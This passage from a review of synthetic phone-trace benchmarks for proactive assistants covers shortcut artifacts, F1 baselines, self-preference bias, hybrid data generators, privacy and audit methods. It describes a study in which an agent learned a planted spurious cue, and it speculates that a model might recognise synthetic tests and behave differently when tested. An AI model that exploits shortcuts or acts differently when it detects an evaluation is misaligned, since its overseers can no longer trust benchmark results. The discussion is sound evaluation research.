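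*Shuffling.* In the clinic example, suppose a researcher swaps the time of the school's call with the time the user switches on Do Not Disturb. The call now comes before the phone is silent, so the user could answer it, and the expected offer is no longer right. The trace also contradicts itself, because it still lists the call as silenced. A lower score could mean that the assistant uses the order of events, or only that the trace no longer makes sense. Researchers have to recheck the labels after shuffling.

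A *persona swap* could change the owner of the clinic trace from a 39-year-old surveyor to a retired man while keeping the message about dropping a child at school. An assistant that then stopped mentioning the school's call would be relying on its expectations about retired men.

Extra noise did not lower scores in KnowU-Bench, but removing irrelevant screens from PIRA-Bench greatly improved GPT-5.2's precision. Neither experiment tested whether models exploit a particular artifact. In ProactiveMobile, when the trigger is a user action, the trace always ends with it, so a better test would add a few ordinary actions after the trigger.

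Harfi and colleagues tested a limited change of generator in ProactBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro had originally written the assistant's side of the conversations that form the context for each test item. The researchers rebuilt conversations from 20 of their plans with GPT-5.5 in that role. The ranking of the tested models stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.80, and the Gemini version appeared slightly harder. The paper does not describe changing the model that plans the user's needs and writes the scoring criteria, so regularities from that model could remain.

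All five tests need a control, because any change can make a trace harder to read. If removing every missed call lowers the score by ten points, the researcher should also test removing the same number of other records at random. A similar fall would suggest that any loss of information lowers the score, whether or not the assistant uses missed calls as a shortcut.

### A planted shortcut

In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that could search the web or run Python code. The training set had 500 factual questions, which benefit from a search, and 500 maths problems, which benefit from code. They added a meaningless cue to every factual question and to none of the maths problems. One cue was a label that looked like an entry in a web index, another was a tag with the word "reference", and a third was an instruction about how to format the answer.

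After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, the agent received each maths problem in two versions that differed only in whether the cue was present. The table shows how often it searched the web and how often it answered correctly. GSM8K is a set of simpler maths problems that did not appear in training.

| Cue | Maths test | Search rate with cue | Search rate without cue | Accuracy with cue | Accuracy without cue |
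|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 40.1% | 0.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 22.6% | 2.7% | 53.4% | 54.0% |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | 21.3% | 1.2% | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 9.5% | 1.8% | 56.4% | 57.8% |
| Format instruction | GSM8K | 9.5% | 0.0% | 81.6% | 93.4% |
| Format instruction | DeepMath | 23.4% | 1.7% | 48.8% | 57.4% |

The cue clearly changed the agent's behaviour, and this effect came from training with cues. An agent trained without them searched at most 1.8 percentage points more often when a cue appeared in the test.

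With the web-index label, the agent searched on 40% of the simpler problems, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without the label. It could ignore the useless search results and still solve the problem. Scoring only the final answer would therefore barely reveal the shortcut. Unneeded offers are easier to detect in a test of proactive assistants if the test includes enough negative cases, because each unneeded offer lowers precision.

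The agent did not pick up every cue. When the researchers put code-related cues on the maths problems, the agent used Python on factual questions with those cues hardly more often than a control agent did. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the agent's limited progress with code, which left it without a strong habit for the cue to trigger. During training, it learned when searching helps, and its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed at 45–50%.

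In a further experiment, the code-related cues were put on the factual questions. The agent learned those questions well, but the cues raised its search rate on maths problems by at most 3.5 points. Cues were most effective when their meaning fitted the tool. This suggests a problem for device traces, because the details that a generator overuses will usually fit the help they call for. For example, a missed call from a school fits an offer to ring back.

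The planted cues were stronger than most artifacts in device traces are likely to be, because each one appeared in all the factual questions and none of the maths problems. The agents in the experiment were also trained on the flawed data. Most models in tests of proactive assistants were not, so they could exploit an artifact only if it matched a pattern they had already learned. The risk is greater for assistants such as the one from Ding and colleagues, which was trained and tested on data from the same generator and roughly doubled its baseline's success rate. Changing one suspected artifact in those test items would be a useful next step.

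### Always offering help

The simplest rule ignores the trace completely and offers help every time. If help is due at a share p of the moments in a test, this rule has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so:

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This gives the familiar 66.7% on a balanced test, but only 3.9% if p is 0.02.

Tang and colleagues tested six models without special training on ProAgentBench, using three styles of prompt. Of the 18 combinations, 15 had an F1 between 66% and 71.3%, and ten had a recall above 90%. The benchmark appears to be roughly balanced, so a program that always answered yes, without looking at the screen, would have an F1 of about 67%. The best F1 was less than five points higher.

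The next table compares some of these results with the rule. The figures for unneeded offers assume that exactly half of the moments called for help.

| Assistant | Speaks when help is due | Speaks when help is not due | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always offers help | 100% | 100% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, step-by-step prompt | 99.0% | 97% | 66.8% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, plain prompt | 96.2% | 86% | 68.1% | 54.9% |
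| DeepSeek-V3.2, plain prompt | 81.1% | 52% | 69.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, step-by-step prompt | 17.1% | 35% | 22.4% | 41.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 was much more selective than GPT-4o-mini, but its F1 was only 1.4 points higher. When prompted to reason step by step before answering, Qwen3-VL-8B became so reluctant to speak that its F1 fell from 66.1% to 22.4%, and it spoke more often when help was not due than when it was. F1 alone would mostly measure how willing each model was to speak.

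Giving the models a memory of the user's past behaviour helped slightly. The best of the three memory methods raised average F1 from 67.5% to 71.6%. Llama-3.1-8B exceeded the rule's score more clearly after fine-tuning on real examples, with an F1 of 78.5%.

These results do not show that the models exploited anything. The models had not trained on the test, so they could not have learned that half of its moments called for help. Their general tendency to offer help happened to suit that mix. The recordings are real, so the shortcut comes from how the researchers selected the test moments, not from a language model's writing. The researchers' difficult negative cases make it harder for a model to rely on obvious signs of inactivity, but they do not make always offering help any less effective.

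The same pattern appears in ProactiveBench. The rates that Lu and colleagues report let us estimate how often each assistant spoke. They fit a total of 227 scored events, slightly fewer than the 233 in the test set. By this estimate, Qwen2-7B offered help at 225 events before fine-tuning on generated events and at 223 afterwards. Its F1 rose from 60.7% to 66.5% because the judge accepted 111 of its offers instead of 99. The training seems to have improved its offers but barely taught it to stay silent. Lu and colleagues also observed that the trained models still tended to help as much as possible.

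A judge can also take a shortcut, such as approving every decision. Half of the 120 decisions in the test were correct, so a judge that did this would have scored an F1 of 66.7%. GPT-4o's F1 as a judge of the assistants' decisions was only slightly higher, at 67.04%.

ProactBench scores only the turns where a suggestion is due, so an assistant that gave specific advice after every message would lose no points for the advice the user did not want. ProactBench does reject generic offers. In one conversation, a user has finished preparing for an event and is about to load the car. "Drive safe" earns no credit, but advice to put the projector stand in last, so that it comes out first, does.

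### Do models do better on tests from their own family?

A language model might interpret a trace more easily if it or a related model wrote the trace. Its judgments about when help is due might also match those of the model that wrote the trace. The clearest measurements come from other tasks, and most of them test a model on its own data, not on data from another model in the same family.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Silencer*, had seven models write tests of maths and language understanding, and then gave all seven models every test. Because some tests are harder than others, the researchers divided each model's score by the average score on the same test. They did the same for tests written by people and calculated:

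self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on the human-written test

Suppose a model gets 60% on a human-written test where the average is 50%, and 52% on a harder test that it wrote itself, where the average is 40%. Its relative scores are 1.2 and 1.3, so its self-bias is 0.1. Yuan and colleagues found an average self-bias of 0.103 in maths and 0.058 in language understanding.

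They also looked for the cause by changing one part of the test at a time:

| Possible cause | How the researchers isolated it | Bias in maths | Bias in language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | The model rephrased questions written by people | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Favourable choice of questions | Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, rephrased and answered the model's questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
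| Repeated mistakes | The model wrote the answer key for questions written by people | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The three figures add up to more than the total, so they probably overlap. Repeated mistakes still matter by far the most. A model that gets a question wrong when it writes the answer key tends to make the same mistake in the test, and the mistake then counts as correct.

A label in a device trace is wrong if the user would disagree with it, for example if it says that someone in a medical consultation would welcome an interruption. Nobody can correct such an error by checking a calculation. If one model writes the labels and a related model is tested against them, both may make the same mistake, and human reviewers may accept the label because it seems reasonable.

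Human-written tests are imperfect standards too. Some models did worse, relative to the others, on most of the generated tests than on the human-written ones. Yuan and colleagues traced this to data contamination, meaning that the human-written questions were in those models' training data.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied translation into English from four less widely used languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 source texts per language, then judged all three models' translations of its own texts. On average across the four languages, every model ranked itself first. The bias was smaller when an independent program judged the translations, so writing the texts and judging the results both contributed.

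The researchers link the effect of writing to repetition. Each model's texts resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts, even on different topics. The models also sometimes repeated phrases in languages they handle less well. Most device traces are in English or Chinese, which should reduce this repetition, but traces may still be repetitive in another way if a model produces only a few versions of a busy Tuesday.

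*Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude models acting as judges tended to give higher scores to other models in their own family, but Llama and Mistral models did not.

The most relevant evidence on proactive assistants comes from ProactBench, by Harfi and colleagues. GPT-5.4 wrote the scoring criteria and judged the answers. GPT-5.5 came first at making useful suggestions after the user had finished a task. The researchers then had two judges from other companies score seven models' answers on a sample of 50 conversations.

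| Judge | GPT-5.5's lead over the second-best model |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 5.0 points |

GPT-5.5 stayed in first place, but at least two thirds of its lead depended on the judge. The remaining lead may still include some family advantage, because the scoring criteria written by GPT-5.4 stayed the same, and a model from the same family could be more likely to make the suggestions they reward. Removing that possibility would require another company's model to write new criteria for the same conversations.

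Other proactive benchmarks show no clear advantage for models when they or a model from the same family helped create or run the test. The models that helped propose the answers in ProactiveMobile had no consistent lead, and in PARE neither Claude 4.5 Sonnet nor Qwen 3 4B did best when the same model played the user. Neither study was designed to measure this effect, and PARE's simulated users differed in how strict they were.

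### Can an assistant tell that a trace is invented?

A model might also detect that it is being tested. Real phone users need no help most of the time, but a test item usually contains something that matters. An assistant that recognised a trace as synthetic could therefore look for the planted detail and respond to it, even if it would have ignored the same detail on a real phone. It might also become more cautious than usual if it predicted that the test would penalise interruptions.

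There is little published evidence on whether models exploit these regularities in proactive benchmarks. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models recognised their own text. This is a different skill from recognising an artificial situation, but it suggests that generated records can carry signs of their origin. Some signs would be easy to find. In the phone logs from GPT-4o, for example, most of the longest gaps lasted a whole number of minutes.

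To avoid revealing the test directly, Harfi and colleagues showed the assistant only the conversation and did not tell it that they were measuring its initiative. The assistant could not read the answers, but it could still notice that the user gives no more than one important hint per message, as the planning model's instructions require.

To test this directly, researchers could first ask a model whether each of several real and synthetic traces came from a real device, and check whether it offers help more often in those it labels as synthetic. Real and synthetic traces may also call for different amounts of help, so the researchers would then need to remove the telltale signs, such as the exact minutes, and see whether the model's behaviour changed.

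### Do simulated tests overstate ability?

Li, Jia and colleagues suggest that tests based on simulated traces may overestimate how well models predict what users intend. They base this on models' low scores on ProCodeBench, which uses real developers' recorded actions. The table shows the share of 759 items where a model described the developer's intention correctly on its first attempt, or in at least one of three or five attempts. The last column shows the best first-attempt result when the model could also search the developer's code, which the researchers tested for four models.

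| Model | One attempt | Three attempts | Five attempts | One attempt, with code search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.57% | 21.61% | 24.37% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.46% | 17.79% | 21.87% | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.43% | 15.68% | 16.21% | 15.02% |
| GLM-5 | 7.77% | 12.65% | 15.42% | 16.73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.77% | 13.44% | 19.24% | 15.81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.59% | 16.34% | 19.10% | 35.57% |
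| MiniMax-M2.5 | 2.77% | 6.46% | 7.91% | Not tested |

These scores are low, but they are not comparable with the earlier results that Li, Jia and colleagues mention. In ProactiveBench, an assistant succeeds if a judge accepts its offer, and several offers may be acceptable. ProPerSim, the simulated home, rates each decision on a scale up to 4. In ProCodeBench, only one intention is correct, and a sensible guess at a different one counts as wrong. An F1 of 66% in one test and a success rate of 14% in another could come from equally capable models. ProactiveBench is also a poor example of a simulated test, because its test events probably came from real activity, although a language model described them.

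Other results suggest that the realism of the traces explains only part of the difficulty. GPT-5.4's success rate rose more than fivefold when it could search the code, so its main problem had been a lack of information. Its rate almost tripled with five attempts, which suggests that many traces fit more than one intention. The paper doesn't report how well experienced developers would do on the same items.

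The researchers already have what they need for a fairer test, but they don't report running one. They could give the same model each real trace and its simulated counterpart, ask the same question about both, and score the answers with the same judge. Much higher scores on the simulated traces would be good evidence that those traces overstate a model's ability.

Models might score higher on simulated traces even without using a shortcut. Simulated developers rarely explore or change their minds, so their intentions may be easier to see. The researchers could test this by adding realistic detours to the simulated traces and removing detours from the real ones. If the gap in scores closed, the missing detours would explain it.

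#### Removing one type of action

Li, Jia and colleagues ran one experiment that shows which records the models use. They removed one type of action at a time from the real traces and retested three models. The table converts their percentages into the number of correct answers out of 759.

| Actions removed | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 103 | 87 | 21 |
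| Cursor selections | 97 | 85 | 24 |
| Copying and pasting | 99 | 85 | 22 |
| View switching | 95 | 81 | 23 |
| Terminal commands | 90 | 75 | 18 |
| Edits | 32 | 24 | 5 |
| Requests to a coding agent | 101 | 86 | 20 |

All three models depended heavily on edits. The code that someone has just written is good evidence of what they want to do next, so this reliance is not a shortcut. The benchmark may exaggerate the importance of edits, because the researchers favoured intentions that involved substantial edits.

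MiniMax-M2.5, the weakest of the three, did slightly better without cursor selections, copying and pasting, or view switching. Li, Jia and colleagues suggest that less capable models may treat these actions as noise. This is plausible, but the gains were only three, one and two more correct answers, which could easily be due to chance.

If selections do distract weaker models, those models could score higher on simulated traces than on real ones without having learned any rule about how the generator writes. Simulated traces contain few selections and plenty of the edits that models use best.

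## How can synthetic traces be checked and improved?

Drawing the basic facts about invented people from a census corrects their mix, and software with fixed screens stops a simulated user from answering an email they haven't opened. Neither method gives a trace realistic timing or the clutter of a real phone. To get these, a benchmark author can generate the numbers with a statistical model, start from recorded logs or add disorder on purpose.

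### Let a program produce the numbers

Language models are good at inventing events in a person's life but worse at producing thousands of timestamps or measurements. *Knowledge-to-Data* (2026) had four models write wireless network traffic to resemble a real dataset. The real and synthetic records overlapped closely on a two-dimensional plot summarising all the features, but comparing one feature at a time revealed larger differences. The paper explains that a language model alone has difficulty reproducing the random properties of a radio signal.

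A hybrid generator divides the work between a language model, which writes the content, and a program, which calculates the numbers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ESL-Bench*, built one for health records. Their 100 invented users have daily readings from wearable devices, such as heart rate and step count, over an average of 1,196 days. The generator works as follows:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview writes a profile with the person's age, illnesses, habits and medication.
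2. It plans the person's health as a story in phases, such as an illness followed by a recovery. The average user has 11 phases of about 106 days each.
3. Each day, a program counts the events that began in the past week. If there are fewer than the limit, the model decides whether to start another. Some events advance the story, and others, such as a cold or a dinner with friends, are just part of ordinary life.
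4. For each event, the model specifies how long it lasts, which readings it changes and by how much, and how quickly the effect builds up and fades.
5. A program calculates every daily reading from these settings.
6. The model drafts the notes for occasional medical examinations, and the program bases the measurements on recent device readings.

#### One event in the equations

In one of the paper's examples, a jogging routine from day 45 to day 90 lowers the user's resting heart rate. The numbers here are invented. The user's normal rate is 68 beats per minute, and the model gives jogging an effect of −3 beats per minute, an onset time R of 20 days and a fade-out time F of 15 days.

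While the event lasts, its strength g on the nth day after the start is:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(6/R)(n − R/2)))

On the mth day after the end, g = e^(−3m/F), and it drops to 0 after F days. The program multiplies g by the effect and adds up all overlapping events to get a total, u. It then applies a soft cap:

Δ = M × tanh(u/M)

M limits the combined effect, and here it is 10. Two events of −8 each would produce a Δ of −9.2, not −16. The day's reading is:

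reading = normal rate + φ × (yesterday's reading − normal rate) + Δ

The full version also includes an adjustment for the day of the week and random noise. Related readings share part of the noise, so a bad day can affect several of them at once. With φ at 0.5, the jogging routine gives these results:

| Day | Strength g | Event's contribution Δ | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 0 | 68.0 |
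| 55 | 0.50 | −1.5 | 65.4 |
| 65 | 0.95 | −2.8 | 62.6 |
| 90 | 1.00 | −2.9 | 62.2 |
| 95 | 0.37 | −1.1 | 65.2 |
| 105 | 0.05 | −0.1 | 67.6 |

The model set a drop of 3 beats, but the heart rate falls by almost 6 because half of yesterday's departure from the normal rate carries over to today, and that departure already includes the effect of jogging. In a long event, the total effect approaches Δ / (1 − φ), which is twice Δ here and can exceed the soft cap. Unless the software corrects for this elsewhere, the effect of jogging in the readings will differ from the effect in the event's settings.

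#### What the audit counts

Finally, the program keeps each reading within a physically possible range and limits its change from one day to the next. An audit found no readings that would have broken these rules without that correction, and the examinations agreed with the device readings in every case. Li, Liu and colleagues take these results as confirmation that the constraints work as intended.

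An audit like this can find only violations of rules that someone thought to write. The audited data have at least one device reading for every user on every day, for up to five years, although 10% of individual values are missing on purpose. Real people sometimes leave their watch on the charger or stop wearing it. The researchers acknowledge that their records are cleaner than real ones, and they list periods when the user doesn't wear the device as future work.

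The language model's work cost about $74 per user, mostly for deciding on events and their effects. Calculating the daily readings added almost nothing.

#### Applying this to a phone

A program could set the times of unlocks, messages and app sessions in a device-state trace using patterns from real phone logs, and a language model could then write the messages. The model would need to see the times, or it might write a 200-word reply to a question that arrived only eight seconds earlier in the trace.

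Gao and Wu describe movement generators that split the work in a similar way, with a language model writing the day's routine and a separate formula picking the places. But a formula can still produce unrealistic numbers, as it did for AgentSociety's trips in Shanghai. Whoever builds the generator has to fit the formula to data, preferably with different settings for different people and kinds of day.

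If no suitable recordings exist, published statistics can provide some of the numbers. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) does this for the records of an invented company. It notes that the standard measures of synthetic data all require the real dataset that the generator is imitating. It also cites a test in which the best generators recovered only about 40% of rare values. On a phone, these would include a parking app that someone opens twice a year, or a call from a child's school.

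### Start from real logs

An author can also take the times and apps from a real log and have a language model replace the private content. This keeps patterns that nobody thought to measure, as long as the log captured them.

*FingerTip 20K* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is one of the larger sets of phone recordings. For a month, 95 people in mainland China used a recording app on their own Android phones. Whenever they were about to do something on the phone, they could open the app, describe their intention in one sentence and choose a type of location, such as "office" or "dining place". They then carried out the task while the app saved screenshots, a structured description of each screen, and every tap, scroll and text entry. The dataset contains 21,437 episodes in 506 apps, with an average of about 11 steps per episode.

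These are real intentions in the users' own words, but the method leaves out a lot:

- *Moments without a task.* The app recorded only when the participant started it, so the data lack ignored notifications, aimless scrolling and hours when the phone lay on a table. An author would have to find negative cases elsewhere.
- *Natural gaps.* Participants could upload at most 12 episodes a day, and the app sometimes reminded them to record. The time between episodes therefore says little about how often they used their phones.
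- *Much of the disorder.* The instructions told participants to avoid redundant actions and not to work too fast, and the researchers deleted low-quality episodes. They did allow typing errors and accidental taps on advertisements.
- *Private matters.* Participants agreed not to upload private information. The researchers removed obvious cases by hand, and a model then checked the first and last screenshot of each episode.
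- *Most kinds of people.* Two thirds of the participants were students, and the average age was 25.9.

Even so, the recordings show what a synthetic trace needs to preserve. Yang, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to predict the user's next intention before it had seen any screenshots. It succeeded in 7.2% of cases when given the time, the type of location, the user's profile and up to 20 earlier intentions. This fell to 6.5% without the profile, 6.1% without the location and 4.1% without the time. A generator that gets the time of day wrong may therefore spoil one of the most useful clues.

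Twenty people tried the same task on 400 episodes and succeeded in 30.3% of them, so even human judges could not predict most real intentions from this information. Evidence-first generation is unlikely to produce many unpredictable cases unless the author asks for them.

#### The privacy risk that remains

Changing the names in a real log does not make it anonymous. If a trace keeps someone's 05:40 train, Thursday evening choir practice and monthly visit to a clinic, a colleague may recognise the person from the train and the choir practice and learn about the clinic visits. Yang, Li and colleagues warn that even anonymised screen recordings can contain unique visual features that identify someone.

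Synthetic data can also reveal whose records were used to make them. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has some information about a person and tries to find out whether that person's data was used to build the generator. An unusually close match between that information and a synthetic record suggests that it was. If all the source data came from patients at one clinic, this would reveal that the person was a patient there. Li, Liu and colleagues note that researchers have demonstrated such attacks on synthetic health data.

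A simple test for copying needs real traces from two equally large groups of similar people. The generator uses only the first group's traces. For each synthetic trace, the author finds the most similar real trace in either group. If the generator has learned only general patterns, about half the matches should come from each group. If 80% come from the first, the generator is copying its sources. The test could still miss a single synthetic trace that copies one person's unusual life, so the author should also read the closest matches.

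A rare combination of habits makes a trace realistic but also makes its owner easy to recognise. Taking each habit from a different person reduces this risk but breaks the connections between habits that made the real log valuable.

### Add disorder on purpose

Several benchmarks first generate an orderly life for the user, then add clutter. *Claw-Anything* (2026), a test of personal assistants, simulates more than three months of activity in dozens of apps and services. At each round, the generator draws either a distraction or an event related to a task, and a language model adapts it to the persona. In a typical distraction, the user drafts an email and discards it, or writes a note and deletes it. Some distractions appear only in the activity log, while others leave a deleted note or a cancelled to-do item in an app. The benchmark also includes contradictory information, clashing appointments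 and tasks that exceed the user's budget.

Models succeeded less often as the share of distractions or the number of conflicting records increased. *Claw-Anything* treats the decline with conflicting records as further evidence that its environment is realistic. This does not follow, because adding a thousand lines of random letters would probably lower the scores too.

*DuMateBench* (2026) measured how clutter affects agents that work with files. It added backups, old versions, duplicated text, conflicting values and damaged content at three levels, up to ten files per task. Five agents, all using the model Opus 4.8, lost between 1.67 and 20.08 percentage points from the normal condition to the highest level. DuMate, the agent that shares the benchmark's name, lost the least. Since all five used the same model, the differences probably come from how each agent's software searches and selects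 files. The results show how well the agents cope with this clutter, but not whether real folders contain as much of it.

#### Why irrelevant noise is not enough

Noise is independent of the answer if it is equally likely in positive and negative cases:

P(noise | help is due) = P(noise | help is not due)

An assistant can safely ignore such noise once it has recognised it. Much of the disorder on a real phone is different, because it has the same causes as the user's needs. These examples, invented for illustration, use the parent from the clinic trace:

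| Type of disorder | Independent of the answer | Connected with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stale entry | An old reminder about a library book | A school pick-up that the user's mother took over last month |
| Conflicting records | Two spellings of a café's name | A calendar entry for the clinic at 09:00 and a message moving it to 11:00 |
| Abandoned task | A half-written shopping list | A half-written message asking the school why it rang |
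| Unrelated activity | Football highlights on the bus | Football highlights in the waiting room because the doctor is late |

Football highlights appear twice in the last row. On the bus they mean little, but in the waiting room they suggest that the consultation hasn't started and the user could take a call. A generator that adds highlights at random would include them as often as it should, but it wouldn't reproduce this connection between the activity and the user's availability.

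It would be better to simulate the cause of the disorder. If a clinic moves an appointment, for example, the generator can add a message about the change and leave the old calendar entry in place. The answer key must then reflect the change. *Claw-Anything* gives the model that writes the scoring rules only noise-free information. This makes the rules clearer, but the model cannot detect when a distraction has changed the right answer.

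The type and amount of noise should also come from data. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) takes its types of noise, including contradictory instructions and incomplete responses from software, from large-scale logs of people using agents. It then deliberately generates difficult examples, so the types are realistic but their frequency and severity may not be.

*Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a numerical setting to control the strength of the noise in users' messages. The mildest noise leaves the user's intention intact, while the strongest makes it uncertain or contradictory. Someone generating traces could adjust this setting until typing errors are as common as in real messages. Traces with the strongest noise would also need new labels, because the right response to an uncertain request may be a question.

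### A checking procedure

Before generating any traces, the author should set aside recordings from two groups of real people, one as the standard for comparison and the other as the reference sample, and use neither to build the generator. The author can then run five checks, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources.

| Check | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for impossible records | Replies that come before the message, or 42 hours of app use in a day | Anything possible but unusual |
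| Comparison of distributions | Wrong gaps, trip lengths or numbers of apps | Contradictions within a trace, and features that nobody measured |
| Real-versus-synthetic classifier | Combinations of features that give a trace away | Whether the difference matters to an assistant |
| Shortcut tests | Details that give away the answer | Unrealistic records that do not affect the answer |
| Human judges | Contradictions, and labels that a user would dispute | Patterns that appear only across many traces |

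No published audit appears to have applied all five to device-state traces. The most thorough related audit covers simulated users in chats. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 language models acting as users with real people who had asked an AI system for help with coding or writing. Each simulated user received the goal of a real conversation. Another model described how each real or simulated user behaved, such as how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 groups and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

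The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergences, where lower values mean closer matches. The reference sample consisted of conversations from different real people with similar goals.

| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained on real conversations | 0.349 | 0.411 |

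Gemini 3.1 Pro's simulated users were the closest to real users on coding, but their divergence was still almost nine times that between two groups of real users. They thanked, greeted and said goodbye too often, and were rarely as terse as real people. UserLM-8b was the closest on writing, although its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

The choice of features greatly affected the result. When Mehri and colleagues compared raw conversations instead of descriptions of behaviour, all the simulators appeared close to real users because the conversations used similar words about similar subjects. A comparison of phone traces could go wrong in the same way if it measured the topics of messages but not when people sent them or whether they replied.

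Choosing the user model at random for each conversation helped only a little. A mixture of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had a divergence of 0.226 on coding. Many simulators probably behave alike, and mixing two similar ones did not help. This similarity also limits a shortcut test that replaces the generator, because if the score stays the same with a second model, the artifact may be absent or both models may produce it.

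#### When a test finds no difference

Statistical tests can also miss differences between real and synthetic data when the sample is small. *HALLMARK* (2026) compared real and synthetic examples of false citations using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For six of nine types of error, the test found no significant difference in title length, number of authors or year. However, the benchmark has only 108 real entries, and the paper acknowledges that such a result may mean either that the data are similar or that there are too few examples to detect a difference.

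An equivalence test avoids this problem. The author sets the largest acceptable difference in advance, perhaps based on the reference sample, and then checks whether the whole range of likely differences falls below that limit. With too little data, the range is wide and the trace collection fails the test.

#### Training a classifier

Mehri and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell real users from simulated ones. With equal numbers of each, guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier's accuracy ranged from 90.92% to 99.63%, depending on the simulator.

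If a classifier separates synthetic device traces from real ones with high accuracy, the cause may be that the synthetic gaps are too regular, or only that the two datasets write dates differently. The author should check which features the classifier uses, remove trivial differences and train it again. All traces from one person should go into either the training set or the test set, so that the classifier cannot succeed by recognising individuals. The author should also test whether the classifier can tell the two groups of real traces apart. If it can do so with 80% accuracy, those groups differ for a reason other than being synthetic, such as the model of phone.

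If a classifier has low accuracy at telling synthetic traces from real ones, that is weak evidence that the synthetic traces are realistic, because a better classifier might detect the differences. For example, a classifier given only the number of events per day can't detect that every synthetic trace ends with the trigger cue.

#### Why people miss wrong distributions

Suppose people cancel one meeting in five, but a generator never cancels any. A judge who sees one synthetic day with four meetings has no reason to be suspicious, because about 41% of real four-meeting days would also have no cancellations, if cancellations are independent. A program that checked 1,000 synthetic meetings and found no cancellations would reveal the problem. Adding more judges would not help if each saw only one day.

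Human judges are still needed for questions that can't be answered by counting, such as whether a parent would want to hear about a call from their child's school during an appointment. They should see real and synthetic traces in random order, without knowing which is which. Rejecting 15% of the synthetic traces as implausible is less concerning if they also reject 12% of the real ones. Showing them 30 traces from the same generator at once would help them notice repeated habits or plots.

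The author needs to rerun the checks after each repair, because correcting one feature can damage another, as the added statistics did in the simulation of office workers. If the author keeps adjusting the generator until one classifier can no longer tell synthetic traces from real ones, the traces may be realistic, or they may only have lost the signs that this classifier detects. The final check should therefore use a new classifier and recordings that were not used in the repairs.
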